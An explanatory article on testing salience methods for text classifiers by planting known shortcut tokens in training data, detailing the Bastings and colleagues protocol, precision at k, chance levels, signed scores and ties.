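# Testing explanations with planted shortcuts: precision at k and mean rank

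## Background: shortcuts, salience methods and faithfulness

Salience methods score each word of a text by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. Developers use them to find out whether a model relies on cues that it should ignore. Several methods are in common use, but they often disagree about the same prediction, and usually nobody knows which words mattered. One way to test the methods is to plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model learned it, and see which methods score it highly.

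### Text classifiers and tokens

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of labeled texts rather than writing rules by hand. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the correct labels.

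The network reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it stores an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that training also adjusts. A text of $n$ tokens enters the network as $n$ embeddings, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, or $x_{1:n}$ for short. The network uses these to compute a score $f_c(x_{1:n})$ for a class $c$, called the logit, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns that score into a probability. Embeddings matter for what follows because, unlike words, they can be changed slightly to see how the output changes.

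### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from its training data and that will probably fail if the data shift slightly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the test described here, words the definition roughly this way. It follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

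Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) give an example from film reviews in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They built a program that edits as little of a text as it can to flip a classifier's prediction, and ran it on a classifier that was 95.9% accurate on IMDB, a large set of film reviews. One review praised the film throughout and ended with "7/10". Changing only that rating to "4/10" made the prediction negative. To check that this was not a one-off, they took 902 reviews that the program had flipped with very small edits and counted which tokens it removed more often than their ordinary frequency would predict. When the target was a negative prediction, four of the top five were ratings: 10/10, 8/10, 7/10 and 9.

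A rating is evidence of whether a review is favourable, but a classifier that relies only on the rating will misclassify reviews where the rating and the rest of the text disagree. The rule also spans several tokens. Bastings and colleagues point out that "3" means little unless it is part of "3 out of 10", with the tokens in that order and close together, which signals a bad review.

Natural language inference also has a shortcut. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the best-known dataset, SNLI, and their word choices often reveal the label. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote as a contradiction that she is *not* taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation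 Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They also trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

A shortcut can be reliable even if it is rare. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance, but only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation. Some word pairs are even more reliable. In the data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), "nobody is" occurs only with the contradiction label.

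Ordinary test accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on shortcuts, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their premise-blind classifier had got each example right. The best of three strong inference models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the examples the blind classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

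### Four families of salience method

A salience method scores every input token by its importance to one prediction. Sorting the tokens from highest score to lowest gives a salience ranking. If the method works and the model has used a shortcut, the shortcut's tokens should rank highest. Bastings and colleagues compare four families of methods, and the formulas below follow theirs.

The simplest family uses the gradient of the class score with respect to a token's embedding:

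$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n})$$

Gradient methods rate a token as important if a small change to its embedding would change the score a lot. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early application to language, justifies this with a Taylor expansion, in which the score near the given input is approximately a linear function whose coefficients are the gradient. Each token's gradient has $d$ entries, which must be combined into one number to rank the tokens. The L1 norm adds up the entries' absolute values, the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the mean averages the entries as they are. A token with the gradient (3, −3) scores 6 by the L1 norm and about 4.2 by the L2 norm, but 0 by the mean because the two entries cancel. The norms avoid this cancellation but are never negative, so they cannot distinguish tokens that support the prediction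 from tokens that count against it.

Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$s(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \cdot x_i$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input extends a practice from linear models, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would react to a change at some position. The product of gradient and input estimates saliency, which is how much the token at that position contributes to the output.

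Both methods fail where the network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$, an input that stands for missing information, to the actual input:

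$$s(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b_{1:n} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{1:n} - b_{1:n})\right) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input's score is their product, 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, with enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

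A black image is a natural baseline for a vision model, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings and conceded that no real text corresponds to them. Other options are the embedding of the token for unknown words, the padding token, or the mask token, which marks a hidden word.

Any of these gradient-based methods can be applied to either the logit or the probability. The choice should hardly affect the ranking for the plain gradient and gradient times input, because by the chain rule the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit, and that factor is the same for every token in the input. For integrated gradients, the factor changes from step to step along the path, so the choice can change the ranking.

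LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradients and so works on models whose insides are closed to the user. It makes many copies of the input, called perturbations, and masks a random subset of tokens in each. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which tokens survived. If $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records the surviving tokens in copy $z$, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

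$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2 / h^2\right)$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies close to the original input, where $D$ measures distance and $h$ is a width that the user sets. The original version of the method also caps how many words may receive a weight. The weight $w_i$ is the salience of token $i$, and it is high if the token's presence tends to raise the classifier's output across many partly masked copies. The user must choose the number of copies (Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000) and whether to replace a masked token with the unknown-word token, the mask token or nothing.

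LIME revealed a real shortcut when Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. "Posting", part of the message header, was among the words with the most weight. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and the mean of the gradient all give signed scores. The Learning Interpretability Tool is an open-source program that displays such scores. Its tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* explains that removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the class, while removing one with a negative score should raise it.

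### The "eastwood" example

Bastings and colleagues open their paper with one sentence from SST2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model from Google that developers adapt to particular tasks. The token "eastwood" was the most important in the input by the L2 norm of the gradient. Gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. Filippova and Ebert (2022) show a similar figure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a later blog post on the same work, but there LIME's score is also middling. This may be because LIME depends on random sampling and on its settings.

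Suppose a developer suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good or bad reviews. Depending on the method, this sentence could be evidence for or against that suspicion. The methods disagree partly because some scores are signed and others are not, so a token that pushes hard against the prediction can have a large norm and a very negative signed score. But gradient times input and integrated gradients also disagree, even though both are signed.

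Sometimes a developer can edit the text instead of relying on salience scores. In an example from the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, the L2 norm and integrated gradients gave noticeable weight to "actress" and "her" in a negative review, while LIME gave both words slightly negative scores. Swapping in "actor" and "his" left the prediction almost unchanged, which suggests that gender mattered little there. But an edit can only test a suspicion that somebody already has. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that people use attribution methods because they cannot foresee every artifact in a dataset.

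### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this can do harm. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning the model did not use.

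An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Faithfulness is therefore what matters for debugging. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

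### Why the usual checks do not settle it

Asking people to mark the words that justify a label, then checking which method agrees with them best, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. In the "7/10" review, a person would mark the praise for the acting. If the classifier used only the rating, a faithful method would highlight the rating and lose marks, while a method that highlighted the praise would score well but miss the shortcut. People cannot tell us which words the model used because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

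Deletion tests don't rely on human judgment. The researcher removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how far the predicted probability falls, assuming that a larger drop means a better ranking. But a text with missing tokens is unlike the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may drop because the input has become unusual, whether or not the removed tokens were important.

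Redundant cues cause a different error. Suppose a review contains two phrases, either of which is enough for a positive prediction. Deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so that phrase is scored as useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that this happens to whichever phrase is deleted first. Retraining the model after each deletion makes the altered inputs familiar to it. But if the retrained model does equally well with a different cue, the test result will wrongly suggest that the cue the original model used never mattered.

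Deletion tests are also somewhat circular. Measuring the drop in score after blanking out one token is itself a salience method, called occlusion, and LIME fits its weights to the results of many deletions. A deletion test will therefore tend to favour methods that work by deletion.

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of would separate a bad salience method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. They turned to axioms instead, and showed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets a certain list of them. This result is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss a case where reasonable methods disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline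 of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics splits it evenly. They call preferring one over the other somewhat subjective.

Earlier comparisons of salience methods each used some stand-in for the truth, such as human reasoning or changes in predicted probability, and Bastings and colleagues report that their recommendations conflicted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. These checks all lack a case where someone knows which tokens the model used. Ordinary data rarely provide such a case, so Zhou and colleagues and Bastings and colleagues each set out to create their own.

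## How a shortcut is planted and checked

Researchers plant a shortcut by changing the training data so that certain tokens predict the label according to a rule they wrote. If the trained model follows the rule, they know which tokens a faithful salience method should rank highest. Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step protocol, which they released in 2021 and published in December 2022 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. One forerunner is data staining, which extended earlier tests that gave models a known set of important features.

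### Data staining

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) changed the labels of the training texts but not the texts. In their illustration, they label every review that mentions cotton candy as positive. A classifier trained on these labels should then classify "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive, and a faithful explanation of that prediction should point to the words "cotton candy".

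The researchers drew two words at random from a dataset's vocabulary, found the training texts that contained both, and gave them all whichever label had been less common among them. They used two words because one-word rules did not produce significant differences between the salience methods. The datasets were film reviews from IMDB, phone reviews from Amazon and book reviews from Goodreads. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression to a simple neural network, and all of them represented a text as a bag of words, which records its words but not their order.

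They compared LIME, SHAP (a variant of LIME whose settings guarantee certain mathematical properties) and a greedy method that looks for the words whose removal changes the output most. A method's score was the share of the two words that appeared among its top k words, for k from one to five. The greedy method usually came first or close to it, but did badly on decision trees.

Before scoring anything, Sippy and colleagues checked that the model had learned the rule. They kept a model only if it agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the held-out texts that contained both words, and average agreement was 95%. They also inspected the logistic regressions and decision trees, whose reasoning a person can read directly, and found that these models gave the two words the most importance.

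For the other classifiers, agreement with the rule does not prove that the model used the two words. Suppose "cotton" and "candy" always appear together in a dataset. A rule about "cotton" then gives the same labels as a rule about "candy", and the model may learn either one. If it learned "candy", a salience method that correctly reported "candy" would score lower. Sippy and colleagues responded by repeating the test with five random rules for each dataset and classifier, so that such mismatches would tend to affect every method equally. They advised using the scores only to compare methods. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but when two words are perfectly correlated, a faithful method would still match the rule only about half the time, as would a method that chose between the two words at random.

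Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, planted the shortcut in the texts instead. They wanted a case with a known answer to test their method for contrastive explanations, which pick out the words that led a model to choose one label rather than a specific alternative. They added a prefix to every hypothesis in a natural language inference dataset. In one version, the prefix was "Indeed," if the premise entailed the hypothesis and "Though," otherwise. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the result. Their method works by masking words, so they masked the prefix in 10% of the training examples to get the model used to such inputs.

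This prefix separates entailment from the other labels but does not help tell contradiction from neutral. The method should therefore pick the prefix when entailment is one of the two labels being compared, and some other word when it is not. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the method did so 98.45% of the time. When Jacovi and colleagues gave the distinctive prefix to contradictions or to neutral examples instead, the figures were 96.9% and 96.1%. However, the prefix always came first, so a method biased towards the first word would also have got many of these cases right.

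Bastings and colleagues also insert tokens into the texts, but at random positions. They ran their test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one token at a time, and they included the gradient-based methods that Sippy and colleagues had left out. They criticise data staining for covering only single-token shortcuts. Sippy and colleagues in fact used two words, but their bag-of-words classifier cannot represent word order, so their experiments could not have tested a shortcut that depends on it. Bastings and colleagues also object that Sippy and colleagues had no strong guarantee that the stained words were the most important ones for the model, and they designed much of their own protocol to provide one.

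### The six steps

1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will carry it.
2. Sample examples from the source data (the original dataset), insert the planted tokens and set the labels by the rule. The source data plus these new examples make up the mixed data. Also build a synthetic test set, in which every input contains the complete shortcut and the rule fixes the label.
3. Train two models of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the source data only. The model trained on the source data is the control model. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
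4. Measure both models' accuracy on the synthetic test set, to check that the model trained on the mixed data has learned the shortcut and that the label cannot be guessed without it.
5. Apply each salience method to the model trained on the mixed data, and rank the tokens of every input in the synthetic test set.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens, which now serve as the ground truth.

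The comparison in step 6 uses two scores, precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that were planted. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens. For some methods, Bastings and colleagues first reverse the ranking so that the tokens that contribute most to the prediction always rank highest.

The training in step 3 takes the most compute, but one trained model is enough to test any number of salience methods. Deletion tests with retraining need new models for each method, because each method deletes different tokens. Bastings and colleagues report that all their experiments took 35 hours on specialised chips.

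### Three types of shortcut

Bastings and colleagues call the planted tokens #0 and #1 in the paper, and "zeroa" and "onea" in the blog post that explains the test. The examples below start from "a charming and fun movie", which has label 1 (positive) in the source data. The ordered-pair sentence comes from the blog post, and the other two are adapted from it.

| Type | Rule | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
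| Single token | "zeroa" means label 0 and "onea" means label 1 | a charming and zeroa fun movie | 0 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "contoken" is also in the text | a charming and zeroa fun contoken movie | 0 |
| Ordered pair | If both tokens are in the text, "zeroa" before "onea" means 0 and "onea" before "zeroa" means 1 | a charming and zeroa fun onea movie | 0 |

The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun movie" gets label 0 under the single-token rule. Under the token-in-context and ordered-pair rules, it keeps its original label, 1, because it contains only part of the shortcut.

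Each type of planted shortcut imitates one that classifiers learn from real data. A single token can stand for a negation word in natural language inference, or for an identity word, such as the name of a social group, that a toxicity classifier treats as a sign of abuse. The two-token types imitate cues like "3 out of 10".

All three types of shortcut are lexical, meaning they consist of particular tokens. Bastings and colleagues chose them because lexical shortcuts are a common fault in text classifiers and because salience methods can only highlight tokens. If a classifier instead reacted to two nouns joined by "and" at a certain place in the sentence, a person would struggle to work that out from a dozen highlighted words, even if the highlights were faithful.

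Other rules would fit the protocol. Bastings and colleagues suggest a token that matters only if it appears exactly three times, or two tokens that matter only if they are within five tokens of each other. In natural language inference, the rule could be that the premise and hypothesis share many words. The tokens that carry the shortcut would then differ between examples, but the researchers would still know which they were.

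### Making the mixed data

To make a synthetic example for the ordered-pair shortcut, Bastings and colleagues randomly choose an example from the source data and an order for the two tokens. They insert the tokens in that order at random positions, then set the label by the rule, regardless of the source text's content.

The planted tokens do not occur in the source data, so Bastings and colleagues have to add them to the model's vocabulary. Existing words would work only if the data contained no counterexamples. If "not" had to mean a negative review, for example, no positive review could contain "not". New tokens have no counterexamples. They also avoid the problem that data staining had with correlated words, because no word in the source data regularly accompanies "zeroa" and could easily be used by the model in its place.

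Random positions keep the model from relying on a fixed position, and they give no advantage to a salience method that favours the start or end of the input. In the two-token types, the tokens are at most 50 tokens apart, which keeps them fairly close together, like the parts of a rating. This limit hardly matters for SST2, where the average input is 20 tokens long, but it does for IMDB, where inputs are about ten times longer.

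The synthetic examples make each dataset 20% larger, so they are one sixth of the mixed data. Bastings and colleagues wanted enough synthetic examples for the model to learn the shortcut, but not so many that the model would get worse at the original task. They did not tune the 20% figure.

Bastings and colleagues also insert one token from a two-token shortcut into some of the original examples and leave the labels unchanged. An example of such a partial shortcut is "a charming and zeroa fun movie" with label 1. They were concerned that if planted tokens occurred only in synthetic texts, the model might treat these texts as a separate kind of input. With the partial-shortcut examples, a planted token can also appear in a text whose label depends on its ordinary words.

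Partial-shortcut examples also push the model towards using both tokens. In the token-in-context type, if "zeroa" never appeared without "contoken", "zeroa" alone would predict label 0 perfectly and the model could ignore "contoken". In the ordered-pair type, the model could predict the label from whichever planted token came first, without checking for the other. If the model used only one token, a salience method that highlighted only that token would be faithful but would get only half the full score. Partial-shortcut examples make these simpler rules give wrong answers during training. The single-token type has no partial-shortcut examples because one token is the whole shortcut.

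### The two checks

Bastings and colleagues planted each of the three types of shortcut in SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, three datasets with two labels each. SST2 and IMDB contain film reviews, labelled by their overall sentiment. Toxicity contains comments from Wikipedia, 9% of which are toxic, and a single abusive phrase is enough to make a comment toxic. The LSTM had about 5 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and BERT had 109 million.

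The model trained on the mixed data should score close to 100% on the synthetic test set, and the control model should do no better than chance. Both conditions held across the nine synthetic test sets, one for each combination of dataset and shortcut type. The control models all scored 50%. Of the models trained on the mixed data, the LSTM had a minimum accuracy of 99.8% and a mean of 99.95%, and BERT had a minimum of 99.7% and a mean of 99.91%. These accuracies are well above the 90% agreement that Sippy and colleagues required.

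The control model's score mainly confirms that the data are sound. Because Bastings and colleagues choose each synthetic example's label at random, the ordinary words should carry no information about it, and a model trained only on the original task should be right half the time. A higher score would mean that something other than the planted tokens predicted the label. With the control model at 50%, the other model's near-perfect accuracy can only come from the shortcut. This shows that the other model follows the rule, but not necessarily that it relies equally on every planted token.

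The models also had to remain good at the original task. Otherwise they might have become simple detectors of planted tokens, and results for them would be weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. The table gives the control models' accuracy on the original test sets. It also gives the drop, which is how many percentage points lower the models trained on mixed data scored, averaged over the three shortcut types.

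| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | LSTM drop | BERT accuracy | BERT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 87.8% | 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 91.9% | 0.0 | 93.5% | 0.2 |
| Toxicity | 92.5% | 0.0 | 93.2% | 0.2 |

The drops in accuracy are small on every dataset, but this is weaker evidence for Toxicity, where only 9% of the comments are toxic. A model that labelled every comment harmless would be right about 91% of the time, so an unchanged accuracy of 92.5% doesn't show much about whether the model still recognises abuse. Accuracy is more informative for SST2 and IMDB, which have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

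Even when the model has learned the shortcut perfectly, other words in the text may also support its prediction, because the planted label is random and matches the original label in about half of the synthetic test inputs. For example, the ordered-pair rule gives "a charming and onea fun zeroa movie" label 1, but "charming" and "fun" also suggest label 1. A faithful method might then correctly give those words some credit. Sippy and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring their methods only on texts whose label the rule had flipped. Bastings and colleagues built additional test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, so that the ordinary words count against the prediction. The salience methods scored very similarly on these sets, which suggests that the overlap between the planted and original labels did not distort the main results.

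## Precision at k

To compute precision at k, Bastings and colleagues set k to the number of tokens in the shortcut, which is 1 for the single-token type and 2 for the other types, and average the share of planted tokens in the top k over the synthetic test set. For a salience method $s$, a trained model $m$ and a synthetic test set $D$, the score is

$$p@k(s) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,top_k(s, m, x) \cap gt_k(x)\,|}{k}$$

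Here $top_k(s, m, x)$ is the set of k tokens that the method ranks highest in input $x$, and $gt_k(x)$ is the set of planted tokens in that input. The numerator is the number of tokens in both sets.

### A worked example

The ordered-pair sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" has seven tokens. Two of them are planted, so k is 2. The table shows three invented rankings of its tokens.

| Ranking | Order, from most to least important | Planted tokens in top 2 | Precision at 2 |
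|---|---|---|---|
| A | zeroa, onea, charming, fun, movie, and, a | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| B | onea, charming, zeroa, fun, movie, a, and | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| C | charming, fun, zeroa, onea, movie, and, a | 0 | 0/2 = 0 |

If a method produced rankings like these for three inputs, its score over the three would be (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

### Why k equals the length of the shortcut

Recall is the number of planted tokens that the method selected divided by the total number of planted tokens. Precision divides the number selected by k instead, so precision and recall are equal when k equals the total number of planted tokens.

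Researchers who evaluate search engines call this version of the score R-precision. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains why a fixed k is awkward. If only 8 documents in a collection are relevant to a query, even a perfect search engine has a precision at 20 of 8/20 = 0.4. With R-precision, a perfect engine scores 1 on every query, so averaging the scores makes more sense.

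The same thing happens with the three rankings above when k is not 2:

| k | Precision, A | Precision, B | Precision, C | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With k = 1, A and B get the same score, although A has both planted tokens at the top and B has only one. With k = 4, all three rankings get the same score. Their recall is also the same, at 1, because each has both tokens in its top four. Zhou and colleagues report precision alongside recall because a method could highlight everything important simply by selecting every feature. Sippy and colleagues used recall for data staining. Recall never falls as k grows, and with two stained words it cannot exceed 0.5 at k = 1.

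Longer shortcuts need a larger k. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model for Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (Hu, Kong and Tu, 2023) followed the same protocol with a shortcut of four adjacent tokens and set k to 4. If shortcut length varies within a test set, k can vary from input to input.

However, a developer looking for an unknown shortcut does not know its length and might well read the top five tokens, which include both planted tokens in all three rankings. Stanford NLP makes a similar objection to R-precision in search, that it is somewhat unclear why anyone should prefer its cut-off to one that suits the application. Precision at k is therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting whether a developer would notice the shortcut.

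### The chance level

A method that orders the tokens at random has an expected precision of k/n on an input of n tokens, k of them planted. Each planted token has a probability of k/n of landing in the top k, so the expected number found is k × k/n, and dividing by k gives k/n.

For the seven-token sentence this is 2/7, or about 0.29. Counting gives the same answer. Of the 21 possible pairs of tokens, 1 contains both planted tokens, 10 contain one and 10 contain none, so the average precision is (1 + 10 × 0.5)/21 = 6/21 = 2/7. The chance level for a whole test set is the average of k/n over its inputs.

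Bastings and colleagues used a random ranking as a baseline. On SST2 it scored 0.06 for one planted token and 0.10 for two. The average SST2 input has 20 tokens, so one would expect scores of about 1/20 = 0.05 and 2/20 = 0.10. On IMDB, where inputs are much longer, it scored 0.00 for one token and 0.01 for two.

When input lengths vary, the average chance level k/n is higher than k divided by the average length. For example, if one input has 10 tokens and another has 30, each with one planted token, the average chance level is (1/10 + 1/30)/2 = 0.067, while dividing 1 by the average length of 20 gives 0.05. The average is higher because the short input's chance level is further above 0.05 than the long input's is below it.

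The effect is clearest in Toxicity, whose comments vary a lot in length. A single planted token lies, on average, halfway down a random ranking, so the random baseline's mean rank of 27 suggests that inputs average about 53 tokens. Dividing k by 53 gives 0.02 for one token and 0.04 for two, but the published baselines are 0.03 for one and 0.06 to 0.07 for two. Some of the gap may be chance, since the baseline comes from a single run.

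The same precision can therefore be impressive on one dataset and poor on another. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced a version of precision at k for images, called relevance rank accuracy. It ranks pixels instead of tokens and sets k to the number of pixels in a marked region, so its chance level is the share of the image that the region covers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used it with regions that people had marked, rather than planted cues. Across 11 models, integrated gradients scored 0.33 to 0.36 on photographs of pets and 0.02 to 0.03 on X-rays of collapsed lungs. The pets covered 29.7% of the image on average, and the marked lung areas covered only 1.4%. The best pet scores were therefore about 1.2 times chance, and the best X-ray scores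 were about twice chance.

### What a score of 0.5 can mean

With k = 2, a score of 0.5 may mean that the method finds exactly one of the two planted tokens in every input, or that it finds both in half of the inputs and neither in the rest. In the first case, a developer might never learn that the shortcut has a second part. In the second, the developer would see the whole shortcut after reading a few examples.

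If the method finds both tokens in a share $a$ of the inputs and exactly one in a share $b$, its precision is $p = a + b/2$. Since $a + b$ cannot exceed 1, $a$ must lie between $2p - 1$ (or 0, if that is negative) and $p$. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the method found the whole shortcut in 80% to 90% of inputs, but with a score of 0.5 that share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. This ambiguity matters in practice because the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six of the LSTM's two-token test sets. Reporting $a$ and $b$ separately would remove it.

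Precision at k also doesn't measure how far below the cut-off a shortcut token falls. In ranking B, "zeroa" is third, just below the cut-off. If it were last, a developer would be much less likely to notice it, but precision at k would still be 0.5, while mean rank would increase.

### Signed or absolute values

With signed scores, the researcher must decide whether to sort them as they are or by absolute value. Suppose a method gives the example sentence these scores for the predicted label:

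| a | charming | and | zeroa | fun | onea | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The top two tokens by signed value are "zeroa" and "movie", so precision is 0.5. The top two by absolute value are "zeroa" and "onea", so precision is 1. But using absolute values can also lower the score. If "onea" had scored 0.2, both planted tokens would have been in the top two by signed value, but "charming" would have been second by absolute value.

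Bastings and colleagues rank tokens by signed score, so they have to reverse some rankings. Their LSTM has a single output, which by the usual convention rises with the probability of label 1. When the model predicts label 0, the token most responsible therefore has the most negative score. Without the reversal, a method that worked perfectly on the single-token shortcut would rank the planted token last in every input with label 0, about half of the total, and its precision would be about 0.5.

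The results suggest that the sign of a score matters in practice. For BERT on SST2 with a single planted token, gradient times input ranked the token first in 29% of inputs, well above chance. Yet the token's average position was 17, worse than the random baseline's 11. For the average to be 17, the token must have been close to last in most of the other inputs, as it would be if it had a large negative score. Sorting by absolute value might have put it first much more often, but Bastings and colleagues did not test this.

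*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) compares signed and absolute versions of the same methods, though with a deletion test. The test uses a RoBERTa model trained to cope with masked tokens, and measures how much more its performance falls from masking the highest-ranked tokens first than from masking tokens at random. On SST2, integrated gradients scored 31.8% with signed values and 13.7% with absolute values. Gradient times input did better with absolute values, scoring 7.1% compared with −3.7% (worse than random masking) for signed values. This test gives signed scores an advantage, because masking only the tokens that support a prediction can push the model towards the opposite label. The paper also notes that publications often leave out which version they used, so readers can only find out from the code.

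Negative scores are common. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) studies how appeals to authority sway language models. It applied integrated gradients to 2.44 million tokens, and about half had negative scores. The most negative were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of". Sorting by absolute value would move such tokens up the ranking, where they could displace planted tokens. The study avoids this by counting only positive scores.

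### Ties

If a researcher sets all negative scores to zero, many tokens tie, and the formula does not specify which of them enter the top k. LIME's cap on the number of weighted words can also produce ties. Suppose LIME gives a weight only to "zeroa", leaving the other six tokens at zero. A program that breaks ties in favour of earlier positions will put "a" second, and one that favours later positions will put "movie" second. Precision is 0.5 in both cases. But if the sentence had begun with "onea", favouring earlier positions would have raised precision to 1, even though LIME gave "onea" no weight.

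Breaking ties at random avoids this. If $h$ planted tokens are safely in the top k, and $t$ tied tokens, $g$ of them planted, compete for the remaining $r$ places, the expected precision is

$$\frac{h + r \cdot g/t}{k}$$

In the example, this is (1 + 1 × 1/6)/2, or about 0.58. Ties can be much larger in image research. One method that Cedro and Chlebus tested scores patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so all 256 pixels in a patch have the same score.

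Some models do not score individual tokens. The classifier that Hu and colleagues built assigns labels to whole phrases, arranged in a tree. To rank the tokens, they start at the top of the tree and compare the two branches at each fork. All tokens in the branch with the higher probability for the label rank above all tokens in the other branch. The classifier always gave the right label to a phrase containing all four planted tokens, but its precision at 4 on SST2 ranged from 77% to 99%, depending on the version and the length of training. Hu and colleagues suggest that ordinary phrases sometimes supported the label more strongly than the planted phrase did.

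### Split words and special markers

BERT splits rare words into pieces, but it keeps the planted words whole because Bastings and colleagues added them to its vocabulary. If "zeroa" were split into "zero" and "a", a single-token shortcut would become two tokens, and k would be 2. A method that highlighted only "zero" would then score 0.5, even though a developer would recognise the word from that piece.

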